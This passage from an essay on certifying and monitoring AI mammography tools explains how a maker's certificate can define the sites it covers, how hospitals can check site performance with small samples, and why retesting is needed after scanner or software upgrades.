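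A certificate that states the range of conditions it covers moves the expensive testing from the hospitals to the maker. It might cover the tested scanners at sites where no more than 15% of images are poor. Site A then only has to sort a sample of its images into clear and poor, which doesn't require diagnosing them. If two out of 100 are poor, the true share is below about 6% at 95% confidence, well under the limit. A similar count would show that the certificate doesn't cover site B, and site C is excluded because its scanner isn't one of those tested. The list of tested scanners has to specify anything that changes the failure rate within a class of images, including software versions, which in British mammography could mean dozens of combinations. A maker could add new combinations through a change plan agreed in advance, but the certificate would stop covering a hospital that upgraded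 its scanner before the maker had tested the new version.

A general claim with site checks resembles the American laboratory rules. The maker shows that the product meets the limit at, say, 90% of sites, and each new site looks for signs that it belongs to the other 10%. The maker has to publish the spread between sites as well as the average, because a site needs both to interpret a small test. Suppose sensitivity averages 90% with a standard deviation of three points between hospitals, and a new hospital finds 24 of its 30 cases. By itself, this result suggests a sensitivity of 80%, with a range of 63% to 91%. But the spread between hospitals is much narrower than the margin of error on 30 cases, so combining the result with the published figures gives a best estimate of about 88%.

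That weighting can also mislead. If the product works poorly with a hospital's scanner, it might find only 18 of 30 cases. The same calculation would estimate that it finds 83% of cases, when the true figure is probably near 60%. The calculation assumes that site performance follows a bell curve, in which sites that far from the average almost never occur. The hospital should therefore apply a fixed stopping rule, such as seven misses in 30, before it averages anything.

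Monitoring has to cover what the first test missed and what changes later. The site can count scans, alarms and rejected images itself, but rare failures need a record shared across sites. The American College of Radiology already runs such a registry, Assess-AI, for imaging AI in everyday use. RDW applied similar reasoning to a new product when it required monthly instead of yearly reports from Tesla.

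A site also needs a rule for when to repeat its test. American mammography rules already require a physicist to re-evaluate the X-ray machine after a major repair. If that requirement also covered software upgrades and the AI that reads the images, a clinic in Grampian's position would have to test the AI on new images before relying on it again.
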